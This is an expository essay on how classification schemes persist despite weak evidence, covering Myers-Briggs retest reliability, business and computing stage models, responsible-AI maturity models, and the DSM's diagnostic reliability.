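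How highly students rated the questionnaire had no significant relation to how many of the sketch's statements they had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Once a description seemed right enough, students credited the questionnaire, and further wrong statements made no difference. Three weeks later, Forer asked the 32 students present to recall their ratings. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered giving it a lower rating.

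Psychologists now call this the Forer effect or the Barnum effect, and *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the literature on it. Menand suggests that the effect applies to the Myers-Briggs profiles by comparing the official description of ENFPs (imaginative people whose world is full of possibilities) with an astrology site's description of Aquarians (deep thinkers who see the world as full of possibilities).

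The comparison is a little unfair, because Forer gave everyone the same text, while the sixteen profiles differ. Someone who dreads parties would probably notice if her profile described a lover of crowds. But her noticing doesn't show that the test is good, since she had already said on the questionnaire that she dreads parties. A self-report test restates people's own answers in a more attractive form, so naturally they recognise them. People may also accept their profiles more readily because none of the sixteen types is a bad one to have.

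A fairer check would be to give people two unlabelled profiles, their own and one for a different type, and count how often they pick their own. Guessing would give 50%. Since people may recognise their own answers in the profile, it would be even better to have colleagues who haven't seen the answers pick for them.

Defenders of the test give more weight to recognition. A 2018 article by Moyle and Hackston, which the Foundation recommends, argues for "experiential validity", meaning roughly that the user's own experience of the results counts as evidence. If validity depends on use, as Messick argued, and the test is used to get colleagues talking about how they differ, then a profile that people recognise partly serves its purpose. But Forer's students also recognised themselves in a sketch from an astrology book, so recognition can't show that the types are any better than star signs,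 even if it may help a workshop along.

### Two sets of figures

Official and academic reviewers have mostly been unimpressed. *In the Mind's Eye* (1991), a National Research Council report on improving human performance, written with the US Army in mind, evaluated the test as an aid to career development. Live Science's *How Accurate Is the Myers-Briggs Personality Test?* quotes the committee on "the troublesome discrepancy between research results (a lack of proven worth) and popularity". Pittenger (1993), in *The Utility of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator*, applied Messick's approach, which requires many kinds of mutually supporting evidence, and found too little to support either the theory or the claims about the test's usefulness. He repeated the warning years later, after McCaulley had recommended the test to consultants who work with managers, including as one part of choosing employees.

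Reviews of the test's reliability look much better. *An Assessment of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Carlyn, 1977) found it "adequately reliable". The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator® Instrument* reports that a 2002 analysis by Capraro and Capraro put reliability across studies at 0.80 to 0.87, with more variation for thinking–feeling. Randall and colleagues could pool only three retest studies, and did so with some caution because the studies differed a good deal. Their estimates were 0.75 or more for three scales and 0.61 for thinking–feeling.

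The publisher's own figures are higher still, but they cover two kinds of reliability. Internal consistency measures how well the answers to questions on the same scale go together in a single sitting. The Myers-Briggs Company reports 0.90 or more on each scale in its national sample, its *MBTI® Form M Manual Supplement* gives 0.86 to 0.92 across groups such as students and retired people, and Erford and colleagues found 0.845 to 0.921. Test–retest reliability measures how closely people's results match when they take the test again, which is what matters to anyone who plans to rely on a type next year. For 1,721 adults who took the test twice, 6 to 15 weeks apart, the company found 0.81 to 0.86. The test comfortably exceeds the usual standard, which the Foundation says is 0.70.

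Critics say people often get a different type when they retake the test. Pittenger observed that as many as 50% do so after as little as five weeks, according to Team Technology's *Myers Briggs Criticisms*, a practitioner's reply to the test's opponents. Menand says more than half do.

The Foundation attributes the dispute to a clash of theories. Its own theory sorts people into types, the rival theory measures how much of a trait they have, and each side has published studies to support its view. On reliability, though, the defenders cite correlations between scores, while the critics cite the share of people whose letters changed. Both sets of figures can be right at once, and some simple geometry shows that they more or less have to be.

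### How a reliable scale produces unreliable types

Suppose many people take the test twice. On one scale, say extraversion–introversion, their scores follow a bell curve, and the test cuts the scale at the median, so that half the people get an E and half get an I. Measure every score in standard deviations from the cut, and let r be the correlation between the first and second scores. The second score is then

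second = r × first + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise follows a bell curve of the same width and has nothing to do with the first score. A person keeps the letter if both scores fall on the same side of zero.

Now plot each person as a point, with the first score along the horizontal axis and the noise along the vertical one. The two are independent and equally spread out, so the cloud of points is round, with the same share of people in every direction from the centre. Two straight lines through the centre divide the cloud. The first letter changes at the vertical axis, where the first score is zero. The second letter changes at a tilted line, where the second score is zero. The angle between these lines is arccos(r), and the people who switch letters are the ones in the two opposite wedges between them. Together the wedges take up a fraction arccos(r)/π of the full circle. Everyone else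 keeps the letter:

chance of keeping the letter = 1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

If the two scores are unrelated (r = 0), the chance of keeping the same letter is 50%. If they match perfectly (r = 1), it is 100%. At r = 0.8, arcsin(0.8) is 0.927 radians, so the chance is 0.5 + 0.927/3.142 = 79.5%, and about one person in five switches. If the four scales are independent of one another, the chance of keeping all four letters is 0.795⁴, or about 40%.

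| Correlation between testings | Keep one letter | Keep all four | Kappa for one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 74.7% | 31% | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 79.5% | 40% | 0.59 |
| 0.81 (publisher's lowest) | 80.1% | 41% | 0.60 |
| 0.86 (publisher's highest) | 83.0% | 47% | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 85.6% | 54% | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 89.9% | 65% | 0.80 |

The publisher's retest figures imply that somewhat more than half of people will get a different type when they retake the test, which is about what the critics say. For 90% of people to keep their type, the correlation on every scale would have to be about 0.997, far higher than either side has reported.

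*The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales* (Ross and Stricker, 1962), an ETS study, calculated reliability, measured as internal consistency, separately for the scores and for the letters. Reliability was generally in the 0.70s and low 0.80s for the scores. It was in the 0.40s and 0.50s for the letters, on an estimate that deliberately erred on the low side. The last column of the table uses geometry to predict a reliability of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for letters based on such scores, which is close to the study's result.

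The switching isn't spread evenly. At r = 0.8, a person's chance of changing letter depends on how far the first score was from the cut:

| Distance of first score from the cut | Chance of a different letter next time |
|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 45% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 25% |
| 1 standard deviation | 9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.4% |

The Myers-Briggs test reliably labels a strong extravert E, but the letter it gives someone near the middle is close to random. On a bell curve cut at the middle, about 38% of people fall within half a standard deviation of the cut. The same problem arises wherever people divide a continuous measure into categories, so an AI model whose test results fall close to a danger threshold could also land on either side by chance.

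The assumptions matter somewhat. If a cut is far from the median, more people keep the commoner letter, although part of that is the chance agreement that kappa removes. The scales aren't quite independent either. Ross and Stricker found judging–perceiving moderately related to two of the others, which probably raises the four-letter figure a little. (It was the scale that Briggs and Myers had added to Jung's three.)

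The most important assumption is that scores form a single hump. Suppose instead that the types are real, with two tight groups, one on each side of the cut, and that only measurement error scatters people around their group's centre. If each centre is two standard errors from the cut, the correlation between testings is 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8, the same as before. But a person lands on the wrong side only 2.3% of the time, so 95.6% of people keep their letter on a retest and 83% keep all four. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 40% should keep all four at the same reliability. A retest in which up to half of people change type fits the bell curve much better.

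Team Technology accepts that the cut-off points cause people to switch types and that the scores form a single peak. It says the peak supports Jung, who thought there were three groups, with the biggest in the middle. If so, the test has no letter for the biggest group and assigns its members to one of the two smaller groups based on a few answers.

The Foundation's other defence is that type theory measures only which side a person's preference is on, not how strong it is. This weakens its case, because the relevant figure is then how many people stay on the same side. A correlation of 0.86 between scores doesn't show this, since the scores can be reliable even if the types derived from them are not.

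### What the scales measure

The test does measure something, and an essay hosted by The Myers-Briggs Company rightly calls "totally meaningless" an exaggeration. In 1989, the psychologists Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared the test with the five-factor model, the description of personality that most academic researchers use, which grew out of statistical analyses of how people describe one another. They found no support for distinct types, but they did find that the four scales measure aspects of four of the five factors: extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The test has no scale for the fifth factor, neuroticism, which is a tendency to worry and feel distressed.

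In an article from NCDA, the American career counsellors' association, the publisher's research director uses this result to defend the Myers-Briggs, arguing that if it measures nothing, then neither does the five-factor model, and that few critics would want to say that. This is a good argument for the scales, but it doesn't support the sixteen types, because the five-factor model doesn't have types.

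The publisher's examples of validity have the same limitation. Introverts spend more time than extraverts on "heads down" work, intuitives are more interested in artistic occupations than sensors, and thinkers score higher on dominance than feelers. The company cites two conference presentations and one of its own manuals for these findings. One would expect such differences between averages from a continuous trait cut in half.

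An obvious remedy is to report the scores. *Evaluation of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* (Ross, 1960), an ETS memorandum, compared three ways of giving people their results: the type, the scores, or both. With scores, a person slightly on the introverted side of average would learn exactly that, and a small change on a retest two months later wouldn't give her a different type. But she also couldn't say "I'm an INFP", and Emre found that devotees call talking in these letters "speaking type". People told Emre that learning their type had liberated them or helped them cope with their marriage, which few of them would probably say about a score slightly below the median.

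The NCDA article says the test isn't a hiring tool and wasn't designed to measure aptitude or predict performance. It therefore can't be validated in the easiest way, by recording people's types and seeing how they do at work. The remaining claims are that it helps with self-knowledge, careers and teamwork. The journalist Annie Murphy Paul, whom Menand quotes, found "scant evidence" for any of them.

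Those claims wouldn't be hard to test. Researchers could take a few hundred teams that were already going to have a Myers-Briggs workshop and divide them at random into three groups. The first would get the usual workshop, the second would get scores instead of types, and the third would get random types and an explanation afterwards. Six months later, someone who didn't know which team had which workshop would measure conflict, staff turnover and the quality of the work. If the teams with random types did as well as the rest, the benefit would have come from spending an afternoon talking about how people differ, which would be much cheaper to provide.

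## Stage models of business growth and computing, and why managers adopted them

Unlike a Myers-Briggs type, which describes a person as they are now, a stage model places a company in a sequence and so provides a forecast and a list of things to do next. This makes it very useful to consultants. Several well-known stage models began with someone arranging the histories of a few companies in order. Readers generally treated that order as a law, and consultants then offered to assess how far along other companies were.

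### From three companies to six stages

The best-documented case is Richard Nolan's model of how companies adopt computers. The Butler Cox Foundation's *Management Conference Transcript* (1979) records a talk on the model's history that David Robinson, a consultant at Nolan's firm, gave to British computing managers. Nolan had arrived at Harvard wondering why computing went wrong so often when it looked so manageable. He plotted three companies' yearly spending on data processing and saw S-shaped curves, with spending rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again. He regarded S-curves as a sign of learning.

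As King and Kraemer (1984), in *Evolution and organizational information systems*, reconstruct it, the first published version of 1973 needed three large assumptions. The computing budget had to stand in for a long list of other things, including technology, company strategy and conditions in the industry. The bends in the budget curve had to mark the boundaries between stages. And the stages had to correspond to the way managers plan, organise and control computing. The 1973 version had four stages, with spending levelling off in the fourth. By 1979 there were six:

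| Stage | What happens in the company | Spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initiation | First applications, often payroll | Low and steady |
| 2. Contagion | Applications spread to every department, with little control | Rises 20–40% a year |
| 3. Control | Top management imposes budgets, planning and charges to users | Held down |
| 4. Integration | The company rebuilds its systems around databases | Rises fast again |
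| 5. Data administration | Departments share common data | Growth slows |
| 6. Maturity | The systems mirror the company's flow of information | Rises slowly |

Nolan called the 1973 version a hypothesis, said it made no claims about cause and effect, and thought that no organisation had yet reached stage 4. A year later he and Cyrus Gibson turned it into advice for managers and reported that some organisations were already there. The predicted levelling-off didn't happen, and Nolan introduced two extra stages at the end of a 1977 book. In 1979 he attributed the failed prediction to new technology and what companies had learned about using it, described all six stages in detail, and announced "a generic and empirically supported theory". He cited studies of 35 companies and of a "large number" of IBM customers and other organisations, but presented no data from them. Claims in Greenberg's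 network of papers on muscle disease came to be stated with more certainty as later papers cited them, whereas Nolan himself made this claim more certain over six years.

### What the clients heard

Robinson told the managers in Birmingham that the stages were the basis for most of his firm's work. Planning began with a "stage assessment", in which the consultants looked separately at a client's software, its technical staff and equipment, its management controls and its users. They based their advice on the result. For example, a company moving into stage 4 should plan how to manage its data, master database technology, and get its steering committee of senior managers to work properly. No company could skip a stage. Asked whether ready-made software would speed up a company's progress, Robinson said the company might reach stage 3 sooner but would regret it more afterwards.

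Robinson acknowledged that Nolan used to hurry past stage 4 in his early talks "because we did not know what it was". Robinson estimated that the earliest users of computers had taken 20 to 25 years to reach the middle of stage 3. His firm was placing clients on a six-stage scale even though few organisations had entered stage 5 and stage 6 was a projection.

Robinson also said that an IBM study of about 6,000 customers had validated both the four-stage and the six-stage version. It is hard to see how one study could have validated both, because growth in spending slows markedly at stage 4 in the four-stage version but accelerates again at that stage in the six-stage version.

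### What the tests measured

The S-curve is weaker evidence than it looks. Strassmann (1976), in *Stages of growth*, pointed out that such a curve can depict the growth of "anything whatever", and that a company's curve is just the sum of its separate projects. Suppose each new application permanently adds $100,000 a year to costs, and a company starts 1, 2, 5, 5, 2 and 1 applications in six successive years. Its budget will follow an S-curve, from $100,000 to $300,000, $800,000, $1.3 million, $1.5 million and $1.6 million, even if nobody in the company has learned anything.

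Many computing budgets don't follow the curve. King and Kraemer cite a 1977 study by Lucas and Sutton of local governments in California, where spending on computing grew roughly in a straight line. A company could still go through stages that don't show in its budget.

Goldstein and McCririck (1981), in *The Stage Hypothesis and Data Administration*, tested a different prediction, that more "mature" computing departments would be more likely to have a formal data administration function. Among the 273 large Canadian organisations they studied, this wasn't the case. Worse for the model, the measures of maturity didn't correlate well enough with one another to count as aspects of the same thing.

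This matters because a stage is a single position, and someone who combines several measures into one position is assuming that they rise together. A standard formula shows how far an average of several measures can be trusted to reflect something they have in common:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of measures and r is the average correlation between them. To use invented correlations as an example, four measures with an average correlation of 0.5 have a reliability of 2 / 2.5 = 0.80. If the average correlation is only 0.1, reliability drops to 0.4 / 1.3 = 0.31, and the average is mostly a mixture of four unrelated facts. Robinson had similarly advised his audience that the four things his firm assessed don't usually move through the stages together. As a consultant, he treated this as a reason to do a more detailed assessment, while Goldstein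 and McCririck thought it cast doubt on the basic premise.

Other results were mixed. *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth* (Drury, 1983) checked the benchmarks that Nolan had prescribed for each stage. The full set didn't validate the model, although individual benchmarks were related to various management issues. The most favourable study was probably *Effect of Organizational Maturity on End-Users' Satisfaction with Information Systems* (Mahmood and Becker, 1985), which surveyed users and computing managers. Together, Nolan's benchmarks were significantly related to how satisfied the users were, but each was a weak predictor by itself. This is some evidence that the benchmarks describe well-run departments, but not that departments reach them in a fixed order.

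Two reviews published in 1984 criticised Nolan's model, though people often cite them as tests that disproved it. In *A critique of the stage hypothesis*, Benbasat and colleagues summarised seven empirical studies from the previous six years and concluded that they cast "considerable doubt" on the model as an explanation of how computing grows. King and Kraemer examined the model's logic and called Nolan's explanation for the missing plateau "merely a rewrite of the premises to accommodate a change in the conclusions". They also doubted that technology was the main driver of growth, since departments want computers for other reasons too, such as gaining status and justifying more staff.

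King and Kraemer had data of their own, from an earlier study of 56 cities in ten countries. The cities with the most "mature" computing policies also had the worst problems with computing. This could be evidence against the model, or it could mean that cities with bad problems adopt more policies. A survey that covers each city only once can't show which. King and Kraemer did not call the model false. They thought that much of its description of the past seemed true, but that more vigorous testing might discredit it altogether.

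### Greiner's phases and a hundred rivals

Stage models of whole companies are older and have weaker foundations. The most influential one comes from Larry Greiner's *Evolution and Revolution as Organizations Grow*, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1972 and reissued with a commentary in 1998. Greiner proposed that a growing company goes through calm periods that each end in a crisis, and that the practices that solved one crisis cause the next.

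| Phase | How the company grows | Crisis that ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creativity | Founders improvise | Leadership: nobody is managing |
| 2. Direction | A strong manager centralises | Autonomy: people lower down want a say |
| 3. Delegation | Local managers decide | Control: the top loses its grip |
| 4. Coordination | Formal systems and planning | Red tape |
| 5. Collaboration | Teams and shared problem-solving | Unknown in 1972 |

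Greiner hoped that readers would find his model obvious and natural, writing that "this type of reaction is a useful test of the model's validity". Forer's sketch from an astrology book would have passed the same test, because his students recognised themselves in it. Twenty years later Greiner acknowledged that his sample was small, mostly second-hand and largely limited to makers of industrial and consumer goods, and he called for a larger, more systematic study.

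Both of these remarks appear in *A terminal assessment of stages theory* (Levie and Lichtenstein, 2010), the most thorough review of such models. Levie and Lichtenstein searched databases, journals, conference proceedings, monographs and dissertations for every stage model of business growth published from 1962 to 2006, excluding student textbooks, and found 104. Fifty were meant to apply to any firm, and the other 54 to particular kinds, such as small or high-technology firms. For each model, they recorded what defined a stage, how many stages there were, why firms were supposed to move between them, and which earlier models it drew on.

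The stage models had little in common. No more than a handful shared any one definition of a stage. Most of the general models had three, four or five stages, but the rest had from six to eleven, and the number of stages didn't converge over time. Models accumulated, from 11 by 1970 to 35 by 1980, 68 by 1990 and 104 by 2006. Of the 104, 44% had no theoretical connection to any other stage model.

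Some of the borrowing was also careless. Lippitt and Schmidt, who proposed an influential life-cycle model in 1967, quoted the writer John Gardner as saying that organisations, like people and plants, have a life cycle. They left out the middle of the passage, where Gardner says that an organisation's cycle "isn't even approximately predictable". Another author credited a colleague with four stages of development, but Levie and Lichtenstein read the colleague's book and found that it contained no such stages and argued against the idea.

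The disagreement over numbers is less damaging than Levie and Lichtenstein make it sound. They reason that if stage theory holds, only one of the models should be correct. But two people can divide the same road into three sections or five, and both maps can be accurate. Whether firms travel along the road in the stated direction is the more important matter, and there the tests went badly:

| Study | Firms | Result |
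|---|---|---|
| Miller and Friesen, 1984 | 36 firms over time | Distinct forms of organisation, in no fixed sequence |
| Tushman and colleagues, 1986 | Minicomputer, cement, airline and glass companies | Most successful firms transformed themselves in crises, in no common order |
| Eggers and colleagues, 1994 | High-potential firms | Nearly 40% didn't follow the predicted path |
| Raffa and colleagues, 1996 | 32 young Italian software firms | Seven forms, in no set order |
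| Garnsey and colleagues, 2006 | 93 high-technology ventures over ten years | Fewer than a third grew in a way that resembled a life cycle |

In a study by Eggers and colleagues, every founder could say without hesitation which of five stages the company was in, but two companies in five hadn't gone through the stages as predicted. The researchers, including Churchill, who had helped devise the model, decided that "stages of growth" was no longer an appropriate name for what they had seen.

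Levie and Lichtenstein slightly overstate their case when they conclude that stage theory has no empirical confirmation. They also report "modest support" for a model of new technology ventures, and a reanalysis of Miller and Friesen's data in which fewer stages fitted better. Whether the reanalysis supported the theory depended on how much weight it gave to firms that didn't move through the stages at all. Levie and Lichtenstein were also proposing an alternative theory, which gave them a reason to be severe. But they do accept that growing firms operate in recognisably different ways at different times. In terms of the six claims, there is some support for the groups and very little for the order.

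### Why the models survive bad results

A stage model is hard to refute if it doesn't define exactly where each stage ends. In 1977 Nolan classified eighteen firms by stage. King and Kraemer infer from the published details that he did this mainly by comparing each firm with the features he already expected at each stage. Firms sorted this way will fit their stage descriptions even if the model is wrong, because they were assigned to stages based on that fit.

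A company that doesn't fit the model can also be explained as delayed. Robinson had seen stage 2 last from three to eight years, and stage 3 could take five or more, so a company that hadn't moved on could be described as still learning. Its divisions might be at different stages, and a company that seemed to have skipped a stage would still have to learn the lessons it missed. Each explanation is reasonable for a particular company, but together they cover nearly everything a company could do. Following the model's advice can also seem to confirm the model. If a consultant tells a client that databases come next and the client buys them, the client has entered stage 4.

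Researchers could close these loopholes by writing down measurable boundaries for five stages and setting a time limit in advance. They would then follow a few hundred young firms and have people who don't know the theory classify each firm every year. Suppose every firm starts in stage 1 and visits each of the other four once. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, so about 4% of firms would follow the predicted one by chance. If 60% did, that would be impressive, but less so than the comparison with 4% suggests. Firms nearly always become more formal as they grow, so any model that puts "informal" before "formal" will get part of the order right.

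Defenders of stage models mostly claim only that the models are useful. Watkins, in *Analysing Stages of IT Development*, notes that many people found Nolan's model a useful tool despite its critics, and lists half a dozen authors who built their own models on it. Strassmann, who had recognised in 1976 that the S-curve was misleading, still recommended thinking in stages as a planning aid, because planners can compare their company's curves with other companies' experience. Robinson said that computer departments often saw his firm as a threat at first but came to welcome it, because it could explain to top management why the departments worked as they did. This defence is fair, because a manager who learns that other companies also had runaway costs, and also overreacted, may panic less.

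Discussing stages can be useful even if their order is wrong, but advice such as "you can't skip this stage" or "buy this next" is worth paying for only if the order is right. Textbooks vary in how clearly they present the stages as uncertain. Levie and Lichtenstein quote one that calls the division into phases "somewhat artificial" but convenient, and another that introduces its five stages by saying that authors "generally agree".

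### Management fashion

The best-known explanation of why supposedly hard-headed managers pay for stage models comes from Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996). It defines a management fashion as a passing collective belief that some technique is at the forefront of management progress. Consulting firms, gurus, the business press and business schools spread these beliefs. They have to compete to sense what managers are starting to want and to describe a technique as the latest thing, because they can't simply force beliefs on gullible managers. Abrahamson warns that any that fall behind come to look irrelevant.

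The demand comes from what other people expect of managers. In discussing the theory, Aksom distinguishes two expectations, that managers be rational and that they keep improving. A stage model satisfies both because it looks like analysis and gives every company below the top stage a next step. Nolan eventually added two stages to his model, which gave companies at the top a next step too. A technique can meet these expectations and still be useful. Some readers were outraged, and others congratulated Abrahamson on exposing unethical consultants. In *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths*, Abrahamson (1996) replied that both groups had missed his point. He argued that fashions deserve serious attention because they are not only a matter of social psychology.

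The main evidence is a case study, Abrahamson and Fairchild (1999), in *Management fashion*, of quality circles, small groups of employees who meet to solve problems in their own work. It followed what different promoters wrote about the circles over the years. Differences in when each kind of promoter started, continued and stopped helped to explain the shape of the boom. The writing was enthusiastic and poorly reasoned on the way up, and became more careful only on the way down. The theory predicts this pattern, but it is one fashion, studied by the theory's author in order to develop the theory, and it traces what people published more than what companies did. (It also divides the life of a fashion into stages.)

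Fashion theory explains why managers wanted stage models better than it explains why the models lasted. Fashions are expected to fade, as quality circles did, but stage models of growth were still appearing after more than forty years, with 20 new ones between 1994 and 2006. Perhaps individual models pass like fashions, while managers always want to be told the next step. A consultancy called Management Systems lists consultants licensed and certified in "Stages of Growth" in countries including Argentina and Kazakhstan, alongside a trademarked "Pyramid of Organizational Development".

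### Maturity models for responsible AI

The newest stage models rate how well an organisation governs its use of AI. Their format, a series of levels for each of several practices, comes less from Nolan's model than from the Capability Maturity Model for software, which has a better record of testing. Microsoft researchers published a *Responsible AI Maturity Model* in 2023. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators, published a *Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap* in 2024, prepared with the consultancy McKinsey. In the same year IEEE-USA, a professional body for engineers, issued a maturity model based on the risk management framework of the US standards institute, NIST.

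Microsoft's model has five levels on each of 24 dimensions and draws on interviews and focus groups with more than 90 specialists and practitioners, a much broader base than three companies' budgets. This evidence supports the claim that practitioners care about these dimensions. It can't show that organisations at level 4 do less harm than those at level 2, and none of the three issuers published evidence of that with its model.

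Researchers could easily start with Goldstein and McCririck's check of whether organisations that score high on one dimension tend to score high on the others. The reliability formula can mislead here because its result rises with the number of dimensions. With 24 dimensions and an average correlation of only 0.1, the reliability of the overall average is 2.4 / 3.3 = 0.73, which is above the usual standard of 0.70 even though the dimensions are almost unrelated. Researchers should therefore publish the correlations themselves.

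Testing against outcomes is harder, for the same reason that the data from the 56 cities were difficult to interpret. An organisation with good AI governance will probably look for failures and record them, so it may report more incidents than a careless one. For a fair comparison, outsiders would have to examine similar AI systems at organisations on different levels, without knowing each organisation's level, and count the faults they find.

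## How official use makes a classification hard to replace

Codification means writing a classification into standards, contracts, insurance rules or law. Once that happens, its authority no longer depends on anyone believing in it. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is meaningless, for example, may still have to put it on the insurance form. A company that loses faith in a stage model can stop paying the consultants, but it's much harder to abandon a classification that other organisations have built into their own rules.

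A codified scheme can survive for decades even if nearly everyone who uses it would prefer another, because switching alone can cost more than it gains. Suppose a better scheme would be worth $10,000 a year to a clinic, but the clinic would have to spend $3,000 a year translating records for each partner, such as an insurer or a laboratory, that still used the old one. With five partners, switching alone would cost the clinic $15,000 a year, so it keeps the old scheme. Its partners do the same if their figures are similar. Switching saves the clinic money only after at least two of the five have switched. If the clinic and its partners all switched together, each would be $10,000 a year better off.

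### The psychiatric manual

By the 1950s the United States had five official classifications of mental disorders, used by the asylums, the army, the navy, the veterans' department and the prisons, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) wanted a single classification, and in 1952 it published the first *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). The APA had sent drafts to 520 psychiatrists, and 241 replied.

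Psychiatrists continued to disagree about diagnoses. American psychiatrists, for example, diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues, as Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*. *The scientific integrity of ADHD* describes insurers' discontent with unregulated payments to clinicians, and *Contested psychiatric ontology and feminist critique* describes their growing reluctance to pay for long psychoanalytic treatments of doubtful benefit.

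The third edition, DSM-III (1980), was meant to reduce the disagreement. Robert Spitzer, who led the work, and his colleagues gave each disorder explicit criteria and left out theories about causes. They knew that agreement alone wouldn't make a diagnosis valid. The usual proposals for validating a diagnosis were to check whether it runs in families, follows a typical course, responds to a particular treatment or shows up in laboratory tests. But there was little information of this kind, and as *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms* explains, the task force left validation for later and hoped that better agreement would make it possible. This was sensible as long as someone validated the diagnoses before everyone came to depend on them.

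(Consensus had its limits as a method. Tyrer (2018), in *Robert Spitzer's legacy*, recalls joking in a lecture that borderline personality disorder had got into DSM-III on the chairman's casting vote. A voice growled from the audience, asking whether he didn't believe in democracy. It was Spitzer.)

People quickly came to depend on DSM-III. In 1982 the psychiatrist Gerald Klerman said that all psychology and psychiatry textbooks used it to organise their contents. *A brief historicity of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, which quotes him, adds that medical schools examined students on the manual's criteria, journal editors expected papers to use its language, and everyone assumed that research proposals would follow it.

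Insurance companies also use the DSM to decide which treatments to cover (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2013). The current edition includes billing codes from the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), according to Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?*, so when clinicians choose a diagnosis, they also choose the billing code. Drug companies test drugs on patients with a single "pure" DSM disorder, and regulators then approve the drugs for that disorder.

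### What the DSM-5 field trials found

Before publishing the fifth edition in 2013, the APA tested some of its diagnoses at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports their agreement as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

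Kappa is hard to picture, but it converts easily into something a patient might ask: if one clinician gives me this diagnosis, how likely is another to agree? If each clinician gives the diagnosis to a share p of patients, a second clinician who guessed would agree p of the time. Kappa is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the clinicians cover:

chance that the second clinician agrees = p + kappa × (1 − p)

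The table applies this to eight of the adult diagnoses, with p averaged over the centres that tested each one.

| Diagnosis | Kappa | Grade in the trials | p | Second clinician agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | Very good | 13% | 81% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | Very good | 44% | 82% |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | Good | 27% | 68% |
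| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | Good | 25% | 60% |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | Good | 29% | 57% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | Questionable | 30% | 50% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | Questionable | 20% | 36% |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | about 0 | Unacceptable | 9% | 8% |

When one clinician diagnosed major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry, a second would have done so about half the time. The criteria hadn't changed since the previous edition, so new wording can't explain the result. Kappa was 0.28 for depression in both adults and children. For other diagnoses, agreement depended heavily on the hospital. Kappa for mild neurocognitive disorder was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles.

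The trial team's main explanation for the disagreement was that patients often have several disorders at once. One clinician might list PTSD, depression, anxiety and an alcohol problem, while another might think PTSD accounted for all the symptoms. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, which is roughly the pattern in the data. Earlier trials had often avoided this problem by excluding unclear cases. If this is right, the clinicians saw the same symptoms but could describe them in several ways because of how the diagnoses are divided.

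The DSM-5 trials counted a kappa as "good" from 0.40, whereas Spitzer and his colleague Janet Williams had required more than 0.7 in the DSM-III trials. By the older standard, only one of the 23 diagnoses with usable results would have counted as good. Spitzer and colleagues objected to the lower threshold in the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, pointing out that the most comparable part of the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 overall.

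The older figure somewhat overstates DSM-III's reliability. Its trials included fewer than six patients for many diagnoses, combined some disorders into broad groups, and in a third of cases had both clinicians rate the same interview. The DSM-5 trials probably measured reliability more accurately. If so, the profession had relied for thirty years on an improvement that came partly from easier tests.

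David Kupfer, who chaired the work on DSM-5, told Psychiatric News (2012) that the "good to very good reliability of most diagnoses" showed that clinicians were comfortable with the criteria. Fourteen of the 23 diagnoses earned those grades. The journal editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* welcomed the results for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder but called the result for major depression "obviously a problem".

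Nothing much happened to major depression as a result. The APA left mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, a new proposal, out of the manual, but it's hard to imagine it doing the same to a diagnosis on which so many prescriptions and insurance claims depended. (A low kappa didn't keep out every newcomer either. Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a diagnosis for children with severe tempers, scored 0.25 and went in.)

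More recent evidence suggests the problem extends beyond the DSM. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases with the ICD. Two doctors agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On a scale comparable to kappa, that is 0.48. Doctors with more experience did no better. Nearly all the doctors recognised the bipolar case, but only 37% to 54% gave the intended diagnosis for the three cases of schizophrenia. The doctors all read the same text, so differences between interviews can't explain the disagreement.

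### The objection of 2013 and the reply to it

A few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, Thomas Insel, director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), announced that his agency would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories". Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* reported that he called the manual "at best, a dictionary". He thought it had ensured that clinicians used the same terms in the same ways, but that the terms lacked validity.

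Insel had already given an example the previous autumn, in a post that the blog 1 Boring Old Man reproduced. A diagnosis of depression required at least five of nine features, so two people could share the diagnosis and have only one feature in common. There are 256 ways to have at least five of the nine, but the criteria also require either low mood or loss of interest. That rules out 29 combinations and leaves 227 that qualify for the same diagnosis.

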